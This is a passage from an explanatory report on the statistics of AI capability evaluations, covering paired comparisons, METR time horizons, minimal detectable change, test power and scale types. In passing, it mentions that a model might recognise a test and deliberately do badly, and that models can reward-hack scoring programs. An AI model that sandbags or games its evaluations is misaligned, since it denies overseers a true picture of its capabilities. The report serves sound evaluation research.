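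Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference between their scores. At ρ = 0.5, two models scoring around 50% disagree on about 50 of the 200 questions. A six-point rise is a net gain of 12 questions, so the new model must be right on 31 of those 50 and the old model on the other 19. If the models were equally capable, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time, as it would with 50 tosses of a fair coin. The rise is therefore some evidence of a real improvement, but it isn't conclusive.

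A correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable working assumption, because Wang found that on many tests a paired difference has about the same variance as a single score. The formula above gives that result when ρ is 0.5.

Pairing also makes repeated runs more useful. It removes much of the error from the choice of questions, and what remains is largely prediction noise, which shrinks as the developer averages over more answers to each question. Wang worked out typical figures for HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems:

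| Comparison of two models | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

The gain from averaging repeated attempts can be larger for closely related models. Wang compared versions of a model that had diverged during training, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. The error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the error from run-to-run variation, so averaging over 36 attempts per task would cut the total error to about a quarter. Making 36 attempts is easy for a multiple-choice question but may be impractical for a simulated cyberattack that takes hours.

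Developers can also make a model's answers less random by lowering its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely words. Miller advises against doing this to reduce variance because it can also change the average score, so the developer would be measuring something slightly different.

### When there are only a few dozen tasks

The ± margins above rely on a normal approximation, which assumes that the error in a score follows a bell curve. This works well for 200 questions and a score near 50%, but it can fail badly for a handful of tasks and a score near zero. Tests of long, independent work by AI agents often have 10 to 50 tasks.

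If a model completes one task out of ten, the standard formula gives 10% ± 19 points, an interval that runs from −9% to 29%, even though a success rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval, which includes every true rate reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 2% to 40%. If a model fails all of 20 tasks, the standard formula gives an error of zero, which implies certainty that the model can never succeed. Yet a model that succeeds 14% of the time would fail all of 20 independent tasks about one time in twenty. For a dangerous capability, the difference between 0% and 14% could be very important.

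Paired comparisons have the same weakness. Suppose that, on a 20-task evaluation, a new model solves five tasks its predecessor failed and fails one its predecessor solved, raising the score by 20 points. If neither model is better, the bell-curve approximation gives about a 10% chance of a split at least this uneven. The correct figure is 22%, found by counting the possible outcomes of six coin tosses, one for each task on which the models' results differ. With so few tasks, analysts should use exact calculations, though even these assume that the tasks are unrelated.

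### Errors that more runs cannot reduce

Averaging repeated runs reduces random error, which pushes a score up on some occasions and down on others, but it doesn't reduce systematic error, which pushes the score in the same direction every time. A common cause of systematic error is weak elicitation. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing budget that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. Better elicitation raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71%, a far larger change than any of the random errors above.

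Testers usually limit how many tokens (fragments of words) a model may use on a task, and a limit that is too low can also reduce its score. Suppose the limit cuts off some of the new model's longer solutions and lowers its score from 58% to 50%. If its predecessor really scores 52%, a six-point improvement would look like a two-point decline. Adding questions would not correct this error. The 95% interval runs from 43% to 57% with 200 questions and from 49.3% to 50.7% with 20,000, so the longer test excludes the true 58% more firmly.

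A model might also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly. Its scores could then be very consistent and still understate its capability. Comparing the old and new models on the same questions would remove this error only if it affected both equally, which it wouldn't if the new model recognised tests more often.

METR chooses each model's scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps, on a small set of practice tasks before running the main test. It then checks whether the model had enough tokens and looks for "reward hacks", in which a model gets credit by exploiting the scoring program without doing the task. Several people review suspicious runs. Undetected reward hacks would raise scores. Automatic scoring in general can also raise them. METR found that the performance of AI agents dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole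 instead of scoring it automatically.

Graders who make mistakes at a steady rate also cause systematic error, especially when success is rare. Suppose a model succeeds on 5% of tasks, and an AI judge wrongly passes 5% of failures and wrongly rejects 10% of successes. The measured success rate will average about 9%, nearly twice the true rate. If the true rate then doubles to 10%, the measured rate rises only to 13.5%, an increase of roughly half. Grading a sample of the answers by hand would let the developer estimate the judge's error rates and correct for them, but more runs with the same judge would not.

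### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measurements show how random and systematic error combine in practice. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete half the time. The paper defines length by how long the task takes a skilled human, so a model with a two-hour horizon may itself work for more or less than two hours.

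METR's Time Horizon 1.1 test has 228 tasks in 79 families of related tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model on the tasks and fits a curve to the results:

log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(human time).

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. They are zero when success and failure are equally likely, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). A higher α means a more capable model, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

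Small differences in success rate make large differences in the horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which implies a slope (β) of about 0.6. At that slope, a model's horizon doubles if its success rate on tasks at the old horizon rises from 50% to about 65%. The earlier example of 20 tasks with six attempts each had a margin of ±18.6 points, which is wider than that 15-point rise. METR fits its curve to all its tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it helps explain why a horizon can be uncertain by a factor of two even after a thousand runs.

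Kwa and colleagues used a bootstrap to calculate an interval. They drew task families at random from the test, allowing repeats, then drew tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks, and refitted the curve. They repeated this many times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This method accounts for the grouping of tasks and attempts, which a simple standard error would ignore.

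In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. The estimates for three successive Anthropic models were:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
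| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The interval for Mythos Preview lies inside the interval for Opus 4.6. A paired comparison would be more precise, because the two models attempted many of the same tasks, so the overlap doesn't show that they are equally capable. In the January note, one of the original paper's co-authors accepts that comparisons between models have somewhat smaller errors, but still sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

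The intervals widened because the models had begun to solve the hardest tasks. Most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, few results show where its success rate would fall to half, and the curve has to be extrapolated beyond the data. (Such ceiling effects also distort the size of gains, which is a separate problem.) Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that METR has fewer very long tasks and has more often had to guess how long they would take people.

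A single task can change the result substantially. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's Joel Becker says that adding or removing one task might change METR's 14.5-hour time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 to 8 or 20 hours. METR now labels all measurements above 16 hours unreliable, including its estimate for Mythos Preview.

The bootstrap doesn't account for error in the human task times, which METR treats as known. Nguyen and Fithian report that the time for each task typically comes from about four attempts, and that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, added this uncertainty to the calculation. Random error in the human times widened the intervals by only 14%, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people moved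 the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error is plausible, because Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the software's maintainers on a set of METR's own software tasks.

An error of this kind affects every model's horizon, so it changes the level much more than the trend. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. A developer could therefore be fairly confident that horizons had doubled but quite unsure whether the latest one had passed a capability threshold set in hours. The exception would be an error that grew with task length, which could have arisen if METR recruited more skilled people for harder tasks. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this possibility.

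The estimates have held up reasonably well when METR changed the test. In January, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 models with more tasks and new software for running them, and the new values mostly fell within the old intervals. Because both the tasks and the computing environment changed, this is better evidence than a rerun of the old test would have been. However, the old intervals were wide, so an estimate could have changed considerably and still fallen within them.

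In November METR extended its measurements again. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original test, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Longer tasks should help show where a strong model starts to fail, but calibrating them is expensive. Lee calculates that timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour.

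METR also added more open-ended tasks, including some that require judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Programs can check most of the older software tasks, but a person has to decide whether a new evaluation is useful, and another person might disagree. Adding such tasks makes the test more like real research but also adds noise from graders.

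## The smallest change a test can detect

Once a developer knows how much a score varies by chance, it can calculate the smallest change in score that chance alone would rarely produce. Medical researchers call this the minimal detectable change. It is part of the distribution-based method and applies to AI with little modification.

### From measurement error to a threshold

Blampied (2022), in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, treats every observed score as a true score plus an error. If a patient's health has not changed, the true scores cancel when a researcher subtracts the first score from the second, and only the two errors are left. Each error has a typical size of one SEM. The variances of independent errors add, so the typical error in the difference is √(SEM² + SEM²), or √2 × SEM. Errors that follow a bell curve stay within 1.96 times their typical size 95% of the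 time. The result is the formula that de Vet, Terwee and colleagues (2006), in *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires*, give:

minimal detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × SEM.

The Reliable Change Index is the same calculation rearranged. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, divide a patient's change by its typical error:

Reliable Change Index = (second score − first score) / (√2 × SEM).

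An index above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as reliable change. In their example, an imaginary patient's score rises from 32.5 to 47.5 on a measure with a standard deviation of 7.5 and a reliability of 0.80. The SEM is 7.5 × √0.20, or 3.35 points, and the typical error of the difference is 4.74. The index is 15/4.74, or 3.16, so the change is reliable. Any change of more than 9.3 points would have counted as reliable.

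Jacobson and Truax also wanted the patient to cross a cut-off, such as the midpoint between the average patient (40 in the example) and the average healthy person (60). The imaginary patient stops at 47.5, short of the midpoint of 50, and so has improved but not recovered. An AI evaluator could not easily copy this step, because the midpoint requires scores from both groups and there is no agreed group of dangerous models.

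A clinician estimates the SEM from a reliability coefficient because patients can't take the same test hundreds of times, but an AI evaluator can usually calculate the error directly. For two models that score about 50% on separate sets of 200 questions, the minimal detectable change is the margin of error for the difference between their scores, which is 9.8 points. If both models answer the same questions and their scores on those questions have a correlation of 0.5, it is 6.9 points. The six-point rise on the virology test is smaller than either figure.

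The method also assumes, as Blampied notes, that competent people give the test under the best conditions, so it does not account for uneven elicitation.

The 5% error rate also applies to only one comparison at a time. A developer who runs 20 independent tests on an unchanged model has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one "reliable" rise. A stricter cut-off lowers that chance but requires more questions. For 40 comparisons, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) raises the cut-off from 1.96 to 3.23 standard errors, which roughly doubles the number needed.

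### Planning a test that will find a real change

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference between two models that a planned test would find with a stated probability, called the test's power and usually set at 80%. It differs from the minimal detectable change, which describes the difference a tester observes.

Suppose the true difference is exactly 1.96 standard errors. The observed difference will land above or below the truth about equally often, so the test will miss the change half the time. To catch it 80% of the time, the true difference must be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, because 80% of a bell curve lies above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. Therefore

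minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error of the difference.

For 200 questions and scores near 50%, the two thresholds are:

| Design | Standard error of the difference | Minimal detectable change | Minimum detectable effect | Chance of detecting a true six-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate questions | 5.0 points | 9.8 points | 14.0 points | 22% |
| Same questions, correlation 0.5 | 3.5 points | 6.9 points | 9.9 points | 40% |
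| Same questions, correlation 0.8 | 2.2 points | 4.4 points | 6.3 points | 77% |

If the developer wants to miss a real change only 5% of the time, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend for dangerous capabilities, 0.84 becomes 1.645. The minimum detectable effect is then 18 points with separate questions and about 13 with shared questions at a correlation of 0.5.

Low power also makes statistically significant results likely to overstate the true rise. With separate questions, an observed rise must be at least 9.8 points to be significant. If the true rise is six points, every significant result will therefore overstate it by at least 60%. A developer who follows up only on significant rises will tend to find smaller ones on retesting.

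Many published comparisons have too little statistical power. Kotawala examined 40 comparisons among five small models on a public leaderboard. In 11 of them, the gap was smaller than the test could detect with 80% power. These included every gap of two points or less and none above five points. On one test of 10,042 questions, two models differed by 0.46 points. The difference was barely significant by one standard calculation (p = 0.049) and narrowly missed significance by a more exact one (p = 0.054). The test had only about half the questions needed to detect a gap of that size reliably.

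Differences between models are harder to detect when a test's questions are related. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge with 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in a top ten were too small to detect reliably. When Kotawala accounted for the grouping of questions by subject, six were too small. Two of the models differed by 6.6 points, and 432 questions would have been enough to detect that gap if the questions were independent. Because the gap came mainly from a few subjects, the corrected number was 13,621, more than the test contains.

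Kotawala also describes how evaluators can easily underestimate the number of questions they need. Several common calculators give the sample size for comparing scores on separate sets of questions, and an evaluator may multiply that number by one minus the correlation to adjust for shared questions. With three of the five tools compared, this gives about half the number required. Distinguishing scores of 65% and 60% at a correlation of 0.3 takes 1,028 questions, but this method gives 515.

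Publishing the minimum detectable effect beside each score would let readers judge such gaps themselves. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) did this for MedHELM, a collection of 35 medical tests for language models. Their figures, for paired comparisons at 80% power, range from 0.7 points on one test to 9.2 on another. A single rule such as "ignore anything under five points" would be too strict for some of these tests and too lax for others.

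### Gains and losses that cancel in the average

A total score can stay almost the same while the model gets much better at some questions and worse at others. Cacioli looked for this by applying the Reliable Change Index to single questions, treating each question as a patient and the share of right answers in ten attempts as the patient's score.

The 2,000 questions came from MMLU-Pro, 500 each from physics, law, psychology and economics. The results for the two pairs of models were:

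| | Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Questions that reliably improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Questions that reliably got worse | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Median size of a reliable change | 50 points | 90 points |
| Questions excluded from the detailed analysis | 52.4% | 67.4% |

The gains of 1.6 and 2.8 points were the net result of much larger changes in both directions. Llama 3.1 got worse in physics and better in the other subjects, and Qwen 3 got worse in law. In the Llama pair, comparing one answer per question missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it found were not reliable.

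The models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Cacioli tested only two pairs at one temperature setting. The detailed results exclude questions on which both versions scored either 0 or 10 out of 10, so they describe only questions of moderate difficulty for these models.

A more serious problem is that the threshold for a reliable change was too low for many of the remaining questions. For the Llama pair it was 16.7 points, or in practice two answers out of ten. But if a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly, its scores on two sets of ten attempts will differ by two or more about half the time. The threshold was this low because Cacioli used one SEM for all questions, and the many questions with no variation reduced it. Cacioli reports that separate estimates by difficulty found even more change, and concludes that the main analysis is conservative. For questions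 near 50%, however, the arithmetic above implies that the analysis counts too much chance variation as reliable change.

Cacioli also compared the counts with 1,000 random reshufflings of the version labels. The count of 254 Qwen questions that got worse failed this test because it was below the cut-off of 299. Both Llama results passed, with 321 questions improved and 270 worsened, but the percentages in the table work out to 220 and 206, which would have failed against the Llama cut-off of 229. The test seems to have checked whether gains outnumbered losses, and may not measure noise at all, since tossing a coin for the direction of each of Qwen's 560 changes would also give a cut-off of about 299.

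Noise still can't explain the largest changes. If a model's ability on a question stayed the same, its score would almost never move by nine answers out of ten, yet about half of Qwen's reliable changes were that large. The study is good evidence that new versions of small models improve on some questions and get worse on others, but weak evidence for the exact share of each.

*What Aggregate Scores Miss*, published in August 2026, supports the same conclusion with larger models and a stricter method. It compares three commercial OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 900 questions with 50 attempts per question. A question counts as changed only if its success rate moves by at least 20 points and the difference is statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions.

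| Models compared | Test | Change in average | Questions improved | Questions worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
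| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Here the reshuffling mixed individual answers from the two models, so it did test for noise. At least 95% of the reshufflings produced no changed questions. The shares would probably be lower on most tests, because the researchers picked tests on which these models gave mixed results.

The 20-point requirement had little effect, though it looks like a threshold for importance. Halving it to 10 points moved the share of changed questions across all the comparisons from 12–24% to 12–26%. With 50 attempts per model, a question near 50% already has to move by about 20 points to be significant. The significance test therefore determined nearly all of which questions counted as changed, and nothing outside the test supports 20 points over 10 or 30.

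Gains and losses that cancel out in the total score could hide the change that matters most for a dangerous capability. Suppose a new model still scores 52% on the virology test, but it has learned to diagnose the failed experiments that usually stop an amateur and has forgotten some textbook facts. A developer who keeps the model's repeated answers to every question can look for such a pattern, though virologists would still have to say which questions matter.

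### When success is rare

Halving or doubling the rate of a rare event is a large relative change but a tiny change in score. The difference between harm rates of 1% and 0.5% is half a percentage point, which is smaller than its standard error of 0.6 points with 400 prompts per model.

Among the eight test suites in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, the power to detect this halving rises from 14.9% for XSTest (250 prompts) to 22.6% for AdvBench (520) and 59.3% for SafetyBench (2,100). Reaching 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts per model if the tester looks for a change in one direction only, and 4,670 if the tester looks for a change in either direction. At a harm rate of 8%, half the suites have enough power.

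These figures depend on assumed harm rates, and the suites do not all measure harmful answers. XSTest measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. It is therefore better to read the percentages as the power of any test with that many prompts. They also assume that the prompts are independent. If test writers produce 25 prompts from each template and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent prompts.

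The same suites can be long enough to show that a model is below a fixed level, even if they are much too short to show whether it has changed. For example, if a model gives no harmful answers to 299 independent prompts, a tester can be 95% confident that its rate of harmful answers is below 1%. A developer with both a capability threshold and a change threshold may therefore need a different number of tasks for each.

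Better elicitation can increase a test's power, as can adding prompts. In a hypothetical example from the red-team analysis, a skilled testing campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, while prompts from a fixed list elicit harm 0.1% of the time from an unsafe model and half as often from a safe one. One failed campaign then gives as much evidence that a model is safe as about 4,400 prompts from the list that all fail to elicit harm. For dangerous capabilities, better elicitation could raise a success rate from 1% to 30%, where ordinary sample sizes are more useful.

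### Why a detectable change need not matter

Some medical researchers have used the minimal detectable change as the change threshold, but others reject this. *Defining score interpretation thresholds for clinical outcome assessments* (Flood, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) found 39 different terms for such thresholds in 318 research articles. One review it cites accepts the minimal detectable change as a proxy for the minimal important difference. In another, Terwee and colleagues insist that the minimal detectable change has no bearing on whether patients find a change important.

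Terwee and colleagues are right, and capability tests show why more clearly than questionnaires do. The detectable change depends on how much testing the developer does. With independent questions and scores near 50%, it is 9.8 points for 200 questions, 1 point for 20,000 and 0.1 for two million. *Music I Care About* (2026) shows a similar decline on real data. In its test of how well models understand music, the gap researchers could detect between every pair of models fell from 30 points with 15 questions to 2 points with 1,500. Sampling more answers per question also lowers the detectable change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites an example from Miller in which this cut the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%, with the same models and questions.

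This extra testing doesn't change what an attacker could do with a model. If the change threshold were set at the smallest change a test can detect, a developer who tested carefully would have to respond to trivial gains. Careless testing would let a developer ignore large gains, and a company that wanted fewer alarms could simply run a shorter test.

In medicine the two thresholds sometimes coincide, which helps explain the shortcut's appeal. De Vet and colleagues describe studies of chronic disease in which the anchor-based threshold was close to one SEM. In studies of muscle and joint disorders that required a larger improvement on the anchor, the threshold was 2.3 to 2.6 SEMs. Norman and colleagues suggested that the half-SD rule works because people can distinguish differences of only about one part in seven, which is close to half a standard deviation. De Vet and colleagues reply that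 this makes half a standard deviation a limit of detection. A patient who fills in a questionnaire both produces the score and judges whether a change matters, so the two thresholds may well be related. The victims of an attack do neither in a virology test, and the test's margin of error has no connection with their interests.

The half-SD rule depends on the sample, which is a worse problem for AI than for medicine. Patients vary from one trial to the next, but trials recruit them from a population that exists independently of the researchers, whereas nobody has defined a population of models. The nine models that Bedi and colleagues tested had average scores between 67 and 77 on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points, so the rule would set the threshold at 1.5 points. If the evaluators had listed only the five models that won most of their head-to-head comparisons,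 the threshold would have been 0.9. Adding one old model with a score of 40 to the original nine would have raised it to 5.3. A developer could therefore change the threshold sixfold by choosing which models to list.

Dividing a change by the standard deviation doesn't make it important either. Jacobson and Truax imagine an obesity treatment that helps patients lose two pounds on average. If patients' results varied little, the standardised effect would be large, though the patients would hardly be healthier.

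The OpenAI comparison includes a case where the importance of a score change depends on how the answers are used. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 under marking that tolerated small differences in format. The decline matters to a company whose software reads the answers automatically, but it would make no difference to a person reading instructions for an attack. Running more attempts would make both figures more precise but would not show which one to use.

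### Using the detectable change as a floor

A developer can use the minimal detectable change as a floor, and should not treat a smaller observed rise, on its own, as evidence that the model has become more capable. The developer should treat the lack of a detectable rise as evidence that nothing important has changed only if the test had enough power to detect an important change.

de Vet and colleagues recommend comparing the two thresholds to see whether a questionnaire can detect the smallest change that matters. An AI developer can do this before testing begins. Suppose experts have decided, on evidence from outside the test, that a five-point rise should alter a decision. With 200 shared questions and a correlation of 0.5, the floor is 6.9 points and the minimum detectable effect is 9.9, so the test is too short. The developer would need about 785 questions for 80% power, or about 315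 if the correlation were 0.8. Since the correlation is itself an estimate, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* sensibly advises adding a margin.

Sometimes a longer test is impossible. *Score interpretation thresholds*, a study of a quality-of-life questionnaire for thyroid cancer, describes scales with a single question and four possible answers. The smallest possible change in a patient's score on these scales is 33 points out of 100. Similarly, the score on a simulated cyberattack with ten tasks and one attempt at each can change only in steps of ten points. When a change is large enough to matter but too small to distinguish from error, the thyroid study advises doctors to treat it as suggestive rather than confirmed. For a dangerous capability, a suggestive rise may be enough to justify the least burdensome response, which is further testing.

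## Whether equal gains in score mean equal gains in capability

Suppose virologists advise a developer that a five-point rise matters for a model scoring 52% on the virology test. The developer writes a five-point threshold into its safety framework and applies it to every later model, including one that starts at 93%. The developer is then assuming that five points represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale.

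### Order and distance

An ordinal scale gives only an order. In a race, for example, first place could mean finishing a second ahead or an hour ahead. On an interval scale, equal distances represent equal amounts, so a rise from 10°C to 20°C is as large as one from 20°C to 30°C. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so one amount can be twice another. The psychologist S. S. Stevens drew these distinctions in 1946, and AI researchers now use them, as in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026). According to *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), abilities on a ratio scale should stay in proportion whichever reference model researchers use to measure them, as temperatures do between kelvin and Rankine but not between Celsius and Fahrenheit, whose zeros differ.

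A test score is a ratio scale for the number of right answers, but not necessarily for the skill the test is meant to measure. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A gain of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved problems. The model may have become better at mathematics in general, or it may have picked up one skill that 60 similar problems required.

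### Lewis's argument that capability has no interval scale

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, extended this complaint to every common measure of AI progress. The argument has four steps:

1. To say how much better one model is than another, or whether progress is speeding up, one needs an interval scale.
2. A score gives equal intervals of capability only if it closely tracks what the test measures, and what the test measures closely tracks the ability people care about.
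3. Every current measure of AI capability fails at one or both of these links.
4. Current measures can therefore rank models but can't give the size of the gaps between them.

Lewis qualifies the first step by noting that people can often tell that one gap is larger than another without having a unit of measurement. The gap in how democratic countries are is larger between the United States and North Korea than between the United States and Iceland, though nobody can say how many times larger. The second step explains why scores can give a meaningful ranking even when the distances between them aren't meaningful. A pupil who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at maths than one who gets four, but it would be odd to call the first pupil 50% better.

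Elo ratings, which come from chess, have equal intervals in the sense that a 100-point lead gives the same expected result at any level. But they measure success against other models, whereas an attacker has to defeat a security system or overcome a biological obstacle. METR's time horizons are measured in hours. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the estimated horizon rose from just under five hours to about twelve. If capability were proportional to hours, that one new version would have been a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined, which Lewis finds absurd. Counted in doublings, the same increase is about one and a third. The measurements alone don't establish which scale tracks capability.

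One reader of Lewis's post replied that temperature is also a matter of convention. Thermometers built on different physical effects may agree only at the two points where they were calibrated to match, and an engineer cooling a quantum computer has reason to use a different scale from a cosmologist. Lewis had partly anticipated this objection, arguing that early thermometers disagreed by small distortions and could be checked against fixed points such as freezing and boiling, whereas measures of AI progress differ in overall shape and have few such outside checks.

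The same reader suggested asking narrower questions, such as how likely a model is to enable a terrorist to produce a virus. This is close to Lewis's own advice, and it is the better approach for dangerous capabilities because the chance that a novice completes a particular procedure has a natural unit, while "general capability" may not. Another reader said that nearly everyone who builds these measures already agrees with Lewis. If so, the argument is a warning to people who use the measures, including developers who write thresholds.

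### Three gains of five points

In a simple example, an attacker can repeat an attempt with little effort, can tell when it has worked, and wants a 95% chance of at least one success. The example assumes that attempts are independent, which simplifies the calculation but is often untrue.

How much a five-point gain in a model's success rate matters depends on the starting score and on the attack. A rise from 0% to 5% makes an impossible attack possible, though an attacker would need about 60 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. A rise from 50% to 55% cuts the number of attempts needed from five to four, and a rise from 93% to 98% cuts it from two to one. That last gain hardly matters to an attacker who can retry, but it could matter a great deal to one who will be caught after the first failure.

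A *floor effect* occurs when a test is so hard that models of different ability all score near zero, and a *ceiling effect* occurs when it is so easy that they all score near the maximum. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes both effects in tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. The models with zero successes, the lowest possible score, may not have been equally far from succeeding. The three successes alone also don't prove that Mythos Preview is more capable. If it and one earlier model were equally capable and had three successes between them, Mythos Preview would get all three about 10% of the time. The failures by several other models strengthen the evidence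 that it is more capable.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 looked alike in early comparisons, partly because both scored near the maximum on many of the tests. Some of these comparisons also used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Newer, harder tests revealed a large gap between the two models in writing code that exploits known software flaws.

The highest achievable score may also be below 100%. CyberGym tests models on 1,507 past software flaws. Epoch AI judged about 5% of the descriptions too vague to identify the right flaw, so it treats 95% as the maximum. A model at 93% could then gain only about two more points, and a score of 98% would call for checking the scoring before treating it as evidence of greater skill.

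### Tasks in a chain

Many attacks require a series of steps, and one failure can end the attempt. If the steps are independent and the model can't recover from a mistake, its chance of finishing ten steps is its success rate per step raised to the tenth power.

| Success at each step | Success at all ten steps | Gain from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | |
| 60% | 0.6% | 0.5 points |
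| 70% | 2.8% | 2.2 points |
| 80% | 10.7% | 7.9 points |
| 90% | 34.9% | 24.1 points |

If an attack has ten independent steps, raising the success rate on each step from 80% to 90% more than triples the chance of completing the attack, from about 11% to 35%. The same ten-point gain from 50% to 60% would barely change the score on a test of the whole attack. A developer who tested only complete attacks would see near-zero scores for several generations of models and then a sudden rise, even if the models had improved steadily at every step.

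A developer who tested only single steps could make the opposite mistake and underrate a gain. An increase in the success rate on each step from 93% to 98% raises the chance of completing all ten steps of a task from 48% to 82%, even though the single-step test looks nearly saturated. In practice, the chance of success usually rises less steeply, because models can sometimes notice and correct errors and a human attacker may help with a step the model can't do.

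Partial credit helps when scores are near zero because it can show progress before the first complete success. The UK's AI Security Institute scores its simulated attacks by the average number of steps completed, and ExploitBench awards up to 16 points for increasing degrees of control over a program. But such scores usually give every step the same weight, and the one step that stops most attackers may matter more than all the others.

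### Putting models and tests on one scale

Item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams, offers a partial repair. In its simplest form, each test-taker has an ability and each question a difficulty, and

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73% if the model's ability is one unit higher, and to 88% if it is two units higher. The analyst estimates the abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best fit the whole table of results. A question therefore counts as hard if capable models fail it, not merely if many models do.

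Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied almost the same formula to whole benchmarks, using each model's average score instead of its answers to individual questions. They fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. An old model that took only easy tests and a new one that took only hard tests can then share a scale, because other models took some of each. Epoch AI publishes a version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its formula is

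expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−*α*(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and *α* its slope. On a benchmark with a steep slope, scores climb from low to high over a narrow range of capability. Adding a constant to every *C* and *D* would change no prediction, and neither would doubling them all and halving the slopes, so the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

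Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives slopes of 0.08 for a benchmark called WeirdML and 0.21 for one called ARC-AGI. With these, the formula converts a rise in score into index points:

| Rise in score | Index points on WeirdML | Index points on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 5% | 50 | 19 |
| 1% to 5% | 21 | 8 |
| 50% to 55% | 2.5 | 1 |
| 93% to 98% | 16 | 6 |

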